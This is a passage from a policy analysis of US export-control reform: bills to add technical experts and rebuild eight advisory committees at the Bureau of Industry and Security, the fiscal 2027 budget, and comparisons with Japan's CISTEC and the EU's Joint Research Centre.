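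Engineers who work on enforcement can also learn things that would improve the rules. For example, an engineer who examines 50 seized shipments may notice that smugglers keep choosing a model just below a limit. But BIS would have to give the engineer time to report such findings to the people who write the rules, and neither request mentions this.

There is also a financial reason to put enforcement first. A client note on Mondaq about the 2027 request quotes Commerce Secretary Lutnick telling Congress that enforcement agents bring in 3 to 10 times their cost in fines each year. An engineer who spots a loophole in a draft rule brings in no fines and may reduce future ones by making the rule clearer, and nobody counts the chips that would otherwise have reached a Chinese military laboratory.

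The 2027 request works out at about $308,000 for each engineer or technical expert, compared with CBO's figure of $390,000 per position under H.R. 7003. BIS could also keep these people for longer than five years, but it might struggle to hire chip designers at ordinary federal pay. BIS could reasonably use the budget for permanent engineers who know many kinds of product, and H.R. 7003 for a few specialists in fast-changing subjects such as chip packaging.

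BIS also proposed a cheaper option in its 2026 request: dropping unnecessary licence requirements and moving staff to the riskiest transactions. If a tenth of applications disappeared, reviewers would have about a tenth more time for the rest. However, someone would have to decide which requirements are unnecessary, and companies will suggest many to drop.

### Eight new committees

H.R. 8284 would rebuild the system of technical advisory committees that BIS has allowed to lie dormant. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, introduced it in April 2026 as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026). BIS would have to appoint eight committees:

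- computing, including chips, AI and quantum computing
- biotechnology
- automation, including robots and advanced manufacturing
- aerospace and space
- advanced materials
- weapons of mass destruction
- emerging and foundational technologies
- regulations and procedures.

Each committee would meet at least every 120 days and advise on technical parameters, licensing and whether the controls were working. Members would serve three years, and BIS would have to name them on its website. Each committee would also send an annual assessment to Congress and the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, so its advice would no longer go only to BIS.

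McCaul's original bill divided each committee's seats equally among industry specialists, national security experts and academics. On a committee of 30, industry would have held ten seats, too few to outvote the other two groups. This would have been the biggest change to the committees' balance since Congress created them in 1972.

In June McCaul offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the three groups but no longer requires equal shares of the seats. BIS could then give 28 of the 30 seats to industry, one to a security expert and one to a professor, subject only to the loose requirement of balance in the federal advisory committee law.

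The June text is weaker in other ways too. BIS would no longer have to send Congress the minutes of each meeting within 30 days or post the meeting schedule. After two years, the Commerce Secretary could change the number of committees in coordination with the other departments. The original bill let the Secretary add committees or change their topics but did not clearly allow cuts. A future head of BIS who disliked the committees could therefore try to get rid of most of them legally.

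Even equal shares would not remove every conflict of interest. Neither text defines a "national security expert", so a missile maker's executive might take one of those seats. A professor may own part of a chip company, and neither text requires members to disclose their investments. Neither specifies whether members should sit as representatives, a status that would exempt them from the main conflict-of-interest law.

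Members would have to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering companies' secrets, policy deliberations and national security information. This would address BIS's reasonable worry about leaks, but it would not fully solve the problem of consulting a company about a limit, because the agreement forbids unauthorised disclosure and does not mention using the information. An engineer who learned in a closed meeting that BIS was considering a limit on link speed could go back to work and favour a design with slower links, without telling anyone why.

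The agreements could also protect BIS from criticism. If a committee warned that a draft rule had a gap and BIS ignored it, a member who told a reporter might be breaking the agreement. Under the original bill, Congress would have seen the warning in the minutes within a month, but under the June text it might have to wait for the annual assessment, and would see the warning there only if the committee included it.

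Running the eight committees would take about $425,000 and 2.4 staff years annually if each needed as much as BIS estimated for its chip and computer committee. That is little money, but BIS would also need engineers to check the committees' advice, and the bill provides neither engineers nor money. The bill doesn't pay committee members either, so BIS might have trouble finding enough academics for all eight.

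Another part of H.R. 8284 would help outside engineers check BIS's limits for mistakes without joining a committee. BIS sometimes imposes a licence requirement by sending a letter to a particular company, as it did with Nvidia in August 2022. Under the bill, such a letter would lapse within 60 days after BIS issued a licence under it, unless BIS published the letter or wrote its terms into a regulation. But the 60 days would start only when BIS granted a licence, so the letter could remain private indefinitely if BIS refused every application.

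Senators Kevin Cramer (R-North Dakota) and Andy Kim (D-New Jersey) had introduced a Senate version by late June, when Bennet (2026) reported on it in *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*. Cramer's office describes the same subjects, three-year terms and non-disclosure agreements, along with reporting to Congress. It doesn't mention how the bill would divide the seats, which affects the quality of the advice more than the number of committees does.

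The House committee approved two other bills on the same day to address problems the new committees would not. H.R. 4920 would require BIS to modernise its computer systems, which might help reviewers at Defense and Energy find the files they need. H.R. 8036 would let Defense, Energy and State submit proposed rules to the Export Administration Review Board, the cabinet-level body that settles licence disputes. An engineer at Energy who found a gap in a chip rule would then have a way to get a correction considered even if BIS was not interested. The committee approved H.R. 8036 by only 25 to 19, probably because it would take some control away from Commerce.

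### Japan and the European Union

Japan's Center for Information on Security Trade Controls (CISTEC) is a permanent organisation that does some of the work American exporters do on committees. It dates from 1989, two years after the public learned that Toshiba Machine had illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Member companies' fees pay for much of its work. CISTEC helps exporters compare their products with the control list, trains their staff, gathers information about risky foreign buyers and passes industry's views to the trade ministry.

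A small exporter that can't afford its own specialist can use one at CISTEC. CISTEC's staff also stay in their jobs, whereas American committee members fly in for a day or two. But exporters fund CISTEC, so the government would be unwise to treat its advice on where to set a limit as neutral. An American version would be most useful for classification and compliance, where honest exporters and BIS mostly want the same thing.

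The European Commission gets technical help from its own scientists at the Joint Research Centre, which is funded mostly by the EU budget. The centre advises on the EU's list of dual-use items and helps train licensing officers, while national governments decide on the licences. This arrangement is closer to what the 2021 commission proposed, and the scientists have no sales to protect. However, they also have no customers or production lines, so they probably have the same trouble as American laboratories in finding out what a chipmaker will release next year.

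### Where the proposals stand

None of the bills appears to have become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Furthest step on record |
|---|---|
| H.R. 7003, 25 experts | House committee approved it 42–2 in April |
| Senate version of H.R. 7003 | Introduced in August |
| H.R. 8284, eight committees | House committee approved it 43–1 in April, with an amendment |
| Senate version of H.R. 8284 | Introduced by late June |
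| Fiscal 2027 budget | House committee approved $450 million for BIS in May; Senate committee's November text has $414.2 million |

Shreve and McCaul both offered their proposals as amendments to the defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. Shreve's text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, June 22, 2026), repeats H.R. 7003 almost word for word, including the mistaken reference in the limit of 25. The House considered only the amendments that its Rules Committee had selected, so offering one did not guarantee a vote. By mid-October the House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators usually add and drop provisions when they combine the two versions, so either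 proposal could still be added or dropped.

The proposed budget increase has more momentum. The House Appropriations Committee approved the full $450 million that the administration requested for BIS, $215 million more than in 2026. The vote on the whole spending bill was only 32 to 28, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026), but that bill also covers the Justice Department, NASA and much else. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) put $414,189,000 in its text of November 12, which would still be a 76 percent increase. The text gives a single total for BIS and doesn't specify how many engineers BIS should hire.

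A late budget would delay the hiring. President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 law on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). Agencies on temporary funding generally can't start new programmes, so BIS may not be able to advertise many of the 38 positions until well into 2027. If Congress passes the budget without H.R. 7003, BIS will have to fill them at ordinary federal pay. The bill alone would let BIS offer higher pay, but BIS would have to fund 25 experts from its existing budget.
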